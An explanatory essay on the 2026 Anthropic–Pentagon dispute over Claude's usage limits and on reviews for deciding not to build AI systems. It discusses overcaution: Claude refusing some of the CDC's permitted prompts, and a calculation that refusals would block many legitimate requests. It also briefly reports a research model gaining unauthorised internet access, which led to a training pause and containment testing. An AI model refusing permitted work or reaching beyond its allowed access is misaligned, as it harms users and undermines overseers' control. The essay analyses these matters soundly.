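Anthropic wrote its limits into contracts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms for military users were looser than those for the public, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. With those exclusions in place, the Pentagon granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million.

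That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on a new military platform. The Pentagon, which now also calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but wanted to keep the two exclusions. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term into every contract for AI services.

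Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. If Anthropic did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

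Amodei (2026) refused in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*. He accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and may choose other contractors, and he offered to help it move to another supplier. He also pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other treated Claude as essential to it.

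On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with the company, including activity unrelated to their military work. OpenAI announced a deal to supply the Pentagon at about the same time. Anthropic's refusal had therefore kept Claude out of two uses but had not prevented the Pentagon from pursuing either with another company's model.

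The talks continued anyway. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Under Secretary Emil Michael wrote to Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to agreeing on contract language.

### Two designations and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, which had to be challenged in different courts, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief. The California court heard the case about the first. The case about the second went to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against having courts manage how the military obtains AI during a war. The United States had been fighting Iran since the end of February.

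The California court ruled on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September, with one of the three judges dissenting.

| Question | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a supply-chain risk under the statute? | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was there good evidence of a risk? | No. Nothing suggested that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and it cannot reach models already in use | Yes. Restrictions built into Claude had stopped government tasks, and the Pentagon could not be sure Claude would perform as needed |
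| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for criticising it in public | Because Anthropic refused a contract term that the Pentagon thought essential |
| Did Anthropic get a fair chance to respond? | No | Yes |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation upheld |

The different wording of the statutes explains part of the disagreement, but the courts also read the same events differently. The California judge had strong evidence that the government did not fear sabotage. The government had considered forcing Anthropic to supply the product, kept negotiating after the designation, and later discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model. The D.C. Circuit had a more ordinary concern, that a model might decline a task in the middle of an operation, which can happen without malice. But a supplier that states its limits in the contract poses a very different risk from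 one that hides a fault in its software, and it is doubtful that Congress had the first kind in mind.

Frazier (2026) makes a related criticism in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, arguing that the appeals court relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading of the law, although Congress's own words show that the law was meant for other threats. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues in its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of bad motive.

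The case was still pending in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the full court to take the case because that court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until it does, the second designation stands. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026) reported that Michael had said in early September, after the California ruling, that Anthropic was still a designated risk.

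The legal dispute is about what a government may do to a company that refuses to let its AI be used for certain purposes. Neither court decided whether the military should use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Even the court that ruled in Anthropic's favour said the Pentagon is free to choose any AI supplier.

### Limits in a contract

A usage policy lists what customers agree not to do with a product, and a company can enforce it only if it can detect violations. Anthropic can do this to some extent with its ordinary commercial model, whose safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene.

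According to the California court, the government's version, Claude Gov, records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the safeguard cannot block anything. Anthropic also cannot read the military's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once it is in use. The court called the usage policy for military work "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing.

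In June 2026 The Next Web reported that Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in a US strike on a school in Minab, Iran. The military's targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision in such cases. If so, the strike did not involve a fully autonomous weapon and broke neither of Anthropic's exclusions. But a company that cannot find out whether its product helped choose a target could not find out whether anyone had confirmed the target either. Amazon gave an answer similar to Amodei's about the Israeli army's alleged use of its face recognition.

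A contract clause may still have some effect even if the supplier cannot check whether it is followed. Military lawyers read contracts, and an officer who wanted to break one would have to involve other people who might object. The Pentagon was determined to remove the two exclusions, which suggests that it expected them to matter, though it may also have objected on principle to a supplier setting conditions.

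Exceptions create another difficulty. Michael told the court that in a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two lines. Michael described this as an approval role in operational decisions. Amodei (2026) had already said in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that operational decisions were the military's role and that the company's exclusions concerned "high-level usage areas". Both descriptions are partly right. A ban on a category of use leaves operations to the military, but if the supplier offers to make exceptions, someone has to call it about a particular operation. A ban without exceptions is less flexible but keeps the company further from military decisions.

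### Limits in the model

The alternative is to train the model to refuse. Comparison data can teach it to turn down individual requests, and companies also write general rules for it to follow. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude on a constitution. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the D.C. Circuit that this training makes Claude follow principles such as balancing helpfulness against avoiding harm, and respecting individual privacy and political freedom. Anthropic has also disabled a few tasks, including making biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons.

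OpenAI reorganised its rulebook in October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and it means that a model should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. The model should ordinarily treat people's instructions as the clearest sign of what they value.

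The two documents differ in what the model considers first. Suppose an official asks a model to combine a person's phone records with their travel history. Under OpenAI's ordering, the model starts with the instruction and then checks whether a boundary or another value conflicts with it, whereas in Kaplan's description it weighs privacy from the start. The answers may often be the same, since OpenAI's values include avoiding harm and protecting human agency. Both approaches depend on the model being able to tell what the request is for.

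One conversation often contains very little information about that. We can express how much with Bayes' rule:

P(forbidden | request) / P(permitted | request) = [P(request | forbidden) / P(request | permitted)] × [P(forbidden) / P(permitted)]

The last term is the odds that the model is working for a forbidden purpose before anyone types anything. The term before it measures how much more common the request is when the purpose is forbidden than when it is allowed. If police looking for a missing person would make the same request just as often as an agency that watches everybody, that term is 1 and the request is not evidence for either purpose.

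If 1 deployment in 1,000 is for mass surveillance, and the request is 20 times as common there as elsewhere, the odds that a given request serves this forbidden purpose are 20 to 999, or a chance of about 2%. A model that refused every such request would turn down about 50 permitted requests for each forbidden one, while always complying would mean helping with the surveillance whenever it was asked.

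Mass surveillance is especially hard to recognise from a single conversation because its scale makes it objectionable. Amodei describes the danger as AI assembling scattered, individually innocuous records into a picture of anyone's life. A conversation about one person shows only that person's picture, so someone would have to look across millions of conversations to see that the agency was doing this to everybody, and with Claude Gov only the government can do that.

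A model may be unable to tell that it is part of a weapon. If it directly controls a launcher, its instructions and tools make the purpose fairly obvious. But engineers could use the model only to label vehicles in photographs and leave the decision to fire to other software. It would then receive the same images and questions as a model that helps rescuers find lorries after a flood. A system prompt, the standing instructions from whoever deploys the model, may describe the wider purpose, but the deployer can leave things out.

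Refusal is therefore most reliable when the harm is clear from the request, as with a recipe for nerve gas. Even then, a model can be wrong about who is asking. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency to adapt the model to its public-health work. The California court treated the refusals as a fault that the company had fixed promptly. The D.C. Circuit cited restrictions that had stopped government tasks "on more than one occasion" as evidence of a national-security risk.

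This leaves a company with an awkward choice between contractual limits and limits trained into the model. In a contract, the supplier can specify exactly what it objects to, but it may never learn of a breach. A trained limit does not depend on the customer's honesty, but it is less predictable, and a government can present it as a defect in the supply chain. However, the Pentagon and its cloud providers evaluate each new Claude model before approving it, and a deployed model does not change by itself, so they can discover many refusals in advance and choose a different product.

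### Purpose limits and danger limits

A useful test of any limit is whether a better model would remove it, and Amodei's two exclusions differ on this. He calls mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values", and more capable AI would make it worse, so this exclusion rules out a purpose. He says that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defence, but that today's AI is not reliable enough and the proper guardrails do not exist. Anthropic even offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make such weapons more reliable. This exclusion is therefore mainly about danger, and it resembles the Axon board's view that face recognition was not yet reliable enough for body cameras. It would not satisfy people who want a treaty banning autonomous weapons because they think a human should judge every killing.

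The distinction isn't exact. Anthropic also told the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. In its statement on weapons, the company said that the weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops, which some people would regard as a permanent objection. But anyone who relies on the company's refusal should know that the company always meant half of it to be temporary.

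Most of the formal procedures that can stop an AI company's work address danger. A safety framework is a company's policy on which capabilities would make a model dangerous and what precautions the company must take before going further. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes reviews at several stages, including one that a model must pass before it moves from research to use by staff and another before release. OpenAI also prepares safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that a model is safe enough.

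These procedures can constrain what a company does. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It resumed when it judged that it had dealt with the danger, with live internet access cut off and its strongest models continually testing the containment.

OpenAI describes stages for checking whether a model is safe enough to proceed, but none for judging whether what people will do with it is worth doing. Anthropic's safety policy is similar. It has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which the company said in November 2026 that it had met. The threshold concerns the pace of progress, and a company can meet it, take precautions and carry on without deciding whether faster progress is desirable.

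Part of this gap exists for a good reason. A general-purpose model has no single task, so reviewers cannot judge its purpose before anybody has chosen one. They can judge whether it would help someone make a biological weapon, but questions of purpose are left to the usage policy, which applies later, customer by customer, and which the company can often enforce only weakly. A model could pass every safety review and then be used to score welfare applicants in a city whose residents never wanted it, and its approval could then cover a use the reviewers had never heard of.

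### Who should be able to refuse a government?

A serious objection to Anthropic's position is that voters choose a president and a Congress, who answer for the conduct of wars, and nobody elected Dario Amodei. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, makes a more careful version of the argument for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank. Thayer grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but thinks the California ruling gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of essential AI keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty matters because soldiers should be able to rely on their software.

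The simplest reply came from Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, who said in May that the government can buy something else if Claude does not meet its needs, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic was declining to take part, which differs from a veto because a veto stops everyone. In the terms used for the other cases, its no-build option covered its own product but not the Pentagon's plans.

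The strength of this reply depends on the market. It was persuasive in February 2026, when Hegseth himself said that there were many other suppliers and OpenAI was ready to sign. Refusing to supply would be much closer to a veto if only one company made a model good enough for the purpose, or if all suppliers adopted the same two exclusions. Timing also matters, because a supplier who refuses before the contract is signed delays the customer, while one who refuses during a war, when the product is already part of the customer's systems, may cause deaths. The record favours Anthropic on timing, since its exclusions had been in the terms from the start, the Pentagon demanded their removal, and Anthropic offered to keep supplying Claude during a transition.

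Another reply is that the public has only sometimes decided, in effect, to allow a use that is "lawful", whereas the Pentagon's formula assumes it always has. Amodei gives the example of detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing, which the government can buy without a warrant. The legislators who let this happen were not thinking about software that could combine such records for the whole population, so treating their silence as consent is a form of ratification.

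This shows that somebody should fill the gap, and Congress has a much better claim to do so than an AI company or a department that wants the product. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) treats the dispute as raising issues for Congress. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind every supplier and every agency, and it would stay in force even if a company changed its mind, as Google did. If Congress instead debated the practice and expressly authorised it, Anthropic could still decline to help, but it could no longer argue that the law had not caught up with AI.

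Companies cannot avoid taking a position in the meantime. A company that agrees to "all lawful uses" has chosen to let the customer decide what the product is for. That may be the right choice for a supplier of office software, but it is harder to defend when the supplier knows better than the customer what the product makes possible. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from Anthropic's understanding of how its models behave and fail. This expertise supports excluding autonomous weapons better than it supports excluding surveillance, because the objection to surveillance rests on political values that Anthropic's staff are no better qualified to judge than anybody else.

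The D.C. Circuit lists 15 outside briefs supporting Anthropic, from groups including retired military officers, 149 former judges, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google, and one supporting the government, from Thayer. These outsiders could comment on the designation after the negotiations had failed, but Amodei and Michael had negotiated the terms between them, exchanging drafts by email for three months. Americans who dislike the result can take it up with their representatives, but foreign civilians, against whom the military would be most likely to use an autonomous weapon, have no representative in Congress and no contract with Anthropic.

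## Reviews before development: tools for deciding not to build

An upstream gate is a decision point, before development or deployment, at which someone can refuse a project because of its purpose. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, by contrast, was about a model that already existed. Researchers and campaigners have proposed several upstream gates, which differ mainly in whether the staff of the organisation that wants the system or the people it would affect would decide.

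### The implication not to design

Studies in human-computer interaction, the field that examines how people use computers, often end with "implications for design", which are suggestions about what to build. In 2011 Baumer and Silberman, in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, argued that researchers should be just as ready to conclude that a technology would be out of place. They suggested three questions:

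- Could an equally good low-tech or no-tech approach replace the technology?
- Might the technology do more harm than the situation it addresses?
- Does it solve a version of the problem that suits a computer, and leave the real problem alone?

A gardener could map warm and cool spots with temperature sensors, or ask a neighbour who knows the local soil and rainfall. Churchgoers who considered a handheld device for taking notes during services thought it might disturb the "inner stillness" of worship. A carbon calculator can show that a hybrid car emits less than a petrol one, but it does little to make anyone consider a bicycle or a bus pass. A comparison of two cars, like the forced choices in the Moral Machine, doesn't let the user reject both options.

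Baumer and Silberman had built systems themselves, and one of their recommendations was "Don't Stop Building". They hoped designers would build fewer systems, and build them where computing was particularly apt. They also wanted researchers to publish the alternatives they had abandoned and explain why. But even if a designer's answers to all three questions weigh against a project, their manager may still want it.

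At a conference session in Barcelona, Barocas, Biega and colleagues (2020), in *When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy*, observed that engineers may be the first to call a project unacceptable but typically have no say in whether it goes ahead. They wanted frameworks that practitioners could use to defend a refusal to their superiors. They also asked what should follow a moratorium, and whether it is possible to regulate a technology out of existence.

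### The Situate AI Guidebook

Kawakami, Coston and colleagues (2024) developed such a framework, *The Situate AI Guidebook*, for public agencies in the United States. Over eight months they worked with 32 people: seven agency leaders, seven developers and analysts, seven frontline decision-makers and 11 community advocates. All four agencies involved were considering new AI tools, and at least one had already abandoned a tool.

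Some of these people had wanted a larger discussion than their agencies allowed. One analyst, whose agency had worked hard to make an algorithm fairer, worried about the "unexamined belief that an algorithm is always an improvement". In another case, leaders asked for a model to find fraud where nobody yet suspected any, much as Amsterdam did. The developers tried to talk them out of it because they expected many false alarms, each of which could lead to an intrusive investigation, and more referrals than investigators could handle.

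The guidebook contains 132 questions that participants thought agencies should discuss before going ahead. Kawakami and colleagues recommend a process with four stages:

1. The agency appoints a facilitator, who chooses which groups of questions to discuss and whom to invite.
2. The participants discuss a selection of the questions. The longest group has 52, of which the guidebook recommends 19. The facilitator notes disagreements and missing information.
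3. The facilitator writes a report with a recommendation, the reasons for it, any follow-up tasks, and the main counter-arguments with a response to each.
4. The agency publishes the report and invites comments at public meetings and online.

Kawakami and colleagues originally required everyone to agree on the recommendation. Participants said this was impractical because people in an agency have different values and goals, and that finding out where people disagreed was more useful.

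Most of the people who deliberate are agency staff. The guidebook lists community members as possible contributors to two of the four groups of questions, but Kawakami and colleagues say that this version is not designed for conversations with outsiders. Affected people may therefore have their first chance to comment after the staff have made a recommendation, which does not bind the agency's leaders.

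### An invented proposal

Suppose a county's housing department wants a model to predict which of its tenants will face eviction in the next six months, so that debt counsellors can call them first. The table gives one question from each group, slightly shortened, and the answer staff might reach.

| Group | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and intended use (52 questions) | If the tool worked perfectly, what problems might it create elsewhere? | Two counsellors see 150 tenants a year and already turn away 80. A perfect list of tenants in trouble would lengthen the queue. |
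| Societal and legal considerations (38) | Do the tool's outputs count as public records? | Nobody knows. A private landlord might be able to request a former tenant's score. |
| Data and modelling constraints (18) | Has the definition of the data changed over time? | Yes. "Eviction" used to mean a court order, but now includes a first warning letter. |
| Organisational governance (24) | Who will monitor the tool after deployment? | One analyst, whose contract ends next year. |

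The county could fix the last three problems. Lawyers could settle the status of the scores, the analyst could relabel the old records, and the department could hire a replacement. But no improvement to the model would fix the first problem, because the county has too few counsellors. If the tool cost $300,000 over three years, the same money would pay a third counsellor $100,000 a year. That counsellor could see 75 more tenants annually, nearly all of those the county now turns away.

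The facilitator's report therefore recommends not building the model. It includes the best argument for building it, which is that some tenants never ask for help and a model might find them. The response is that the rent records already show who has missed a payment, so the county can write to those tenants and offer each an appointment. Staff will ask the tenants' association whether people would answer such a letter, and will reconsider the model if the counsellors ever have time to spare.

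This refusal is easy because it serves the county's own purpose. Even if there were plenty of counsellors, tenants might object to the county searching their records for signs of future debt. The guidebook would help staff notice that objection, but it has no rule for weighing it against the benefits. Staff could list it among the counter-arguments, write a sincere response and recommend going ahead. The published report might then endorse the purpose, though readers could at least see the objection and judge the response.

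Some of the guidebook's questions also lean towards adoption. One is whether there is enough "buy-in from middle managers", which is sensible to check once an agency has decided to build. The guidebook's questions compare a tool with current practice but do not directly cover what else the agency could do, so in the invented case somebody had to come up with the idea of hiring a counsellor. The OECD's *AI in Government Suitability Canvas* (2026), a newer worksheet for public-sector teams, corrects this by having them compare AI with credible non-AI alternatives. A team may decide to refine an AI idea, defer it or replace it with something simpler.

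We do not yet know whether the guidebook changes decisions. The four agencies planned to try it, but no results seem to have appeared. On the project's website, Kawakami and colleagues still call the first version a work in progress. Participants helped write the questions and thought them important, but this is weaker evidence than a record of proposals that agencies dropped after discussing them.

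Nesta, a British innovation charity, has given outsiders a larger role. It ran 36 workshops in which 281 members of the public and users of social care examined two AI tools, Magic Notes and Consult. Each review produced a label that summarised public confidence in the tool and recommended safeguards. The developers accepted every recommendation, giving participants more influence than most consultations do. Taking part also increased people's trust in the public sector's use of AI. This is welcome if the tools deserve the trust, but an organisation that counts greater trust as a success has less reason to want a review to reject a tool.

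### Why organisations abandon systems

Chappidi and Singh looked for decisions not to build in two places. They first searched an incident database of 2,109 entries and found 143 where the organisation's response included a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped". They discarded 52 because no AI system was involved or the organisation had not really abandoned the system. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the remaining 91 cases. About half of the 81 involved bias, and about half involved privacy or security.

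The survey of practitioners gave almost the opposite result. Ethics was a factor in only 3 of its 17 cases, while development difficulties, such as poor data, were a factor in 14. In 12 cases, including all 3 involving ethics, the organisation had abandoned the system. In the other 5, it had carried on although the respondent thought it should have stopped. One of these 5 overruled respondents had warned that a system might invent facts, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first".

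The difference is largely due to how Chappidi and Singh found the cases. People add entries to the database because a system has caused harm or controversy, so most entries involve an ethical complaint and a system already in use. A project that ends in a meeting leaves nothing to report. A simple example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that organisations abandon 1,000 projects:

| | Abandoned | For ethical reasons | For other reasons |
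|---|---|---|---|
| Before deployment | 900 | 90 | 810 |
| After deployment | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Ethics accounts for 140 of the 1,000 decisions, or 14%. Suppose that the database omits every project abandoned before deployment, but includes 60% of the later ethical cases and 4% of the other later cases. It will then contain 30 ethical cases and two others, so ethics will appear to account for 94%.

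The survey has its own biases. Chappidi and Singh recruited volunteers through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, and 28 people gave usable answers. The respondents were AI practitioners describing their own organisations, and some may recall poor data more easily than ethical objections to a project. Others may have dropped a project for technical reasons before anyone considered its ethics. We can't estimate from either sample how often ethical concerns stop a project, but together the samples suggest that many projects end for reasons the public never hears about.

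Even public reasons can be incomplete. Critics complained that Alpaca, a language model from Stanford, could spread misinformation, but when the university withdrew it, a spokesperson mentioned only the cost of maintaining it. Chappidi and Singh suggest discouraging unethical systems by making organisations write down what data, maintenance and possible lawsuits would cost. This may well persuade a manager when an ethical argument would not. But even if the ethical objection remains, the argument from cost stops working once the system becomes cheap.

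The survey also gives some support to early review. Four teams had trouble obtaining ground truth, meaning reliable records of what they wanted to predict. One wanted to identify fishing vessels with a high risk of labour abuses, and gave up while still defining the problem. Two others stopped only after training a model. Discussing the guidebook's questions about data might have saved them that work. However, few respondents described any formal process for deciding whether to build, and one said their organisation needed "a centralized AI strategy".

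### What late refusal costs

The alternative to an early review is often a campaign against a system already in use. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns to have an algorithm abandoned, of which 24 had succeeded. That 60% success rate can't be generalized to all campaigns, because the researchers chose well-documented cases from a range of fields and counted a product as abandoned if even one customer had dropped it.

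Johnson and colleagues found that campaigns tend to go through six phases, though not always in order. Critics discover a system or its harms, gather evidence, publicise it and argue with the system's owner. The owner, or a court or legislature, then decides whether to repair or abandon the system. In the final phase, which they call death, the owner stops using the system and deals with the consequences.

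People can take a long time just to find out that a system exists. Pittsburgh had been experimenting with a crime-prediction algorithm for more than a year before the public learned of it. Missouri, by contrast, published its plans for an algorithm to allocate home care before using it, and legal-aid groups and researchers then worked with nurses to estimate how it would affect 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues cite Missouri's openness in arguing that early notice sometimes leads an owner to abandon a system before it does any harm.

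Going to court is slower and more expensive. In Idaho, lawyers for people whose care an algorithm had cut spent 2,000 hours and more than $40,000 on expert advice before they reached a settlement. The settlement restored their clients' original budgets, but in most cases where owners abandoned an algorithm after deploying it, they did not reconsider the decisions already made with it, so people wrongly denied a job or a benefit did not have the denial reversed.

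Abandoned systems also return, sometimes under other names. A month after Los Angeles police stopped using PredPol, a crime-prediction product, its maker renamed itself Geolitica. The company had contracts with dozens of other cities, many of them undisclosed. In 2023 another police supplier, SoundThinking, acquired some of Geolitica's intellectual property and kept versions of the software running. A city that refuses a product protects only its own residents, because the vendor can still sell it to other cities. Legal bans like those in the EU's AI Act avoid this problem within the territory they cover.

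### Consent and public votes

Hodel and Kotut (2025), in *AI Has No Rights*, propose a much stronger requirement, under which AI systems could affect only people who had explicitly approved them. Before going ahead, the operator would write a statement explaining the system's purpose, data, energy use, risks and benefits. The people the system would affect, including those who would never use it, would decide whether to approve it, and the operator would compensate them for the effort of understanding the proposal. Anyone affected without having approved the system, or in a way they had not approved, could file a complaint, which might lead to a fine or a halt.

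Hodel and Kotut give the example of a teacher who wants a chatbot to help write quizzes and grade essays. The school's administrators and the pupils' parents might approve it for one school year, on the condition that it does not talk like a human. If some parents object, the teacher can do without the chatbot or add a second one that reflects different values. Refusal is clearly possible here, but Hodel and Kotut leave out giving up when they list what an operator can do after failing to win approval. They list three options: changing how the system behaves, changing whom it affects, or seeking approval for a combination of systems.

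Hodel and Kotut concede that their ideal is "practically infeasible". We can see why if we assume that each of n families approves with probability p, independently of the others. Then

P(all n families approve) = pⁿ

If each of 30 families is 95% likely to approve, the chance that all of them do is 21%. With 600 families, it is practically zero. A rule requiring everyone's consent would therefore stop nearly every large system, including popular ones. Hodel and Kotut also suggest calculating the share of affected people who approve. A school might go ahead if 80% of families agreed, but this would amount to a vote, and the other 20% would have to live with a system they had refused.

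The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at almost every mental task. The ban would last until there is broad scientific consensus that such AI will be safe and controllable, as well as strong public support. Requiring public support means the public could reject superintelligence even if scientists thought it safe. But the statement does not specify how to measure that support, or in which countries, and as a petition it cannot bind AI companies.

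US voters had a more practical way to refuse in November 2026, when they voted locally on whether to restrict data centre construction. Most of the results went against the industry, whose opponents were worried about utility bills, water use and air pollution.

These votes were about whether to build data centres near the voters' homes, not about what AI should be for. A town might reject a data centre that would have served medical researchers, while a computer elsewhere scores its residents for welfare fraud. The company may also build in the next town, just as PredPol sold to other cities. Local votes are well suited to deciding on local harms such as noise or water shortages, but an AI model rarely affects only the people who live near its computers.

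### Objections to early review

An early review has to judge a system that nobody has tested. Amsterdam could not have known in 2019 that its model's bias would change direction in the pilot. But staff can often tell at the start whether they have suitable records, whether anyone can act on a prediction, and whether the people affected object to the purpose, none of which depends on how well the system will perform. Kawakami and colleagues advise agencies to return to the other questions as they learn more.

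However, repeated reviews may each end in "not yet", while the sunk-cost effect makes the agency less willing to stop. An agency can reduce this risk by deciding in advance what result would end the project, as Amsterdam did with bias. It could do the same for objections to the purpose, for example by agreeing to stop if most of the people affected still oppose the system after hearing the case for it.

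Reviews can also become paperwork. Kawakami and colleagues tried to prevent this by writing questions that are hard to answer with a yes or no, although a fair number of those they wrote still can be. They also let agencies choose which questions to discuss so the guidebook would fit their existing work. This makes it easier to use, but an agency in a hurry can choose the comfortable questions. Making reviews compulsory would ensure that agencies carried them out, but might also encourage them to do the minimum.

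One way to detect a review that is only a formality is to count how many proposals it rejects. If one proposal in ten deserves to fail, a competent reviewer has about a 1 in 200 chance of approving 50 in a row. Fifty straight approvals would therefore be suspicious, unless staff had learned to withdraw weak proposals before the review. Agencies could make this check possible by publishing both rejected and accepted proposals.

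Any review that stops bad systems will sometimes stop good ones. In child welfare, an early review might have rejected risk scores because of the objections parents raised in Stapleton and colleagues' workshops, yet the trial by Grimon and Mills suggests that scores can prevent injuries to children. Such mistakes are hard to notice because a rejected system produces no results to show which children it would have helped. Reviewers therefore need to examine how well people are doing without the system, as some of the guidebook's questions require.

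A mistaken refusal often only delays a project, though. Many respondents to Chappidi and Singh's survey expected their organisations to return to abandoned projects when they had more time or staff. A mistaken approval can be harder to reverse. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could abandon a stand-alone chatbot quite easily, whereas officials who lost an algorithm for assessing benefits had to hurriedly train human assessors. This suggests reviewing systems more strictly if other work will depend on them, and less strictly if an agency could switch them off the next day. Reviewers should still not assume that waiting is safe, because a delay can do serious harm when the system would prevent serious injuries.

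None of these methods suits general-purpose models well, because such models have no single purpose to review. This is partly why companies' own safety reviews mostly examine dangers. Hodel and Kotut would review each use, so that people who know its purpose can judge it, and responsibility would pass along the chain of suppliers. In their classroom example, the teacher answers to the parents for how the chatbot is used, and can complain to the company that supplied it if its information was false.

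A use can be reviewed in advance only if someone proposes it first. A county can hold a workshop on a plan to buy an eviction model. But if a caseworker pastes a tenant's file into an ordinary chatbot and asks whether the family is likely to fall behind on rent, the county has begun predicting evictions without a project, a budget, or a meeting where someone could have objected.
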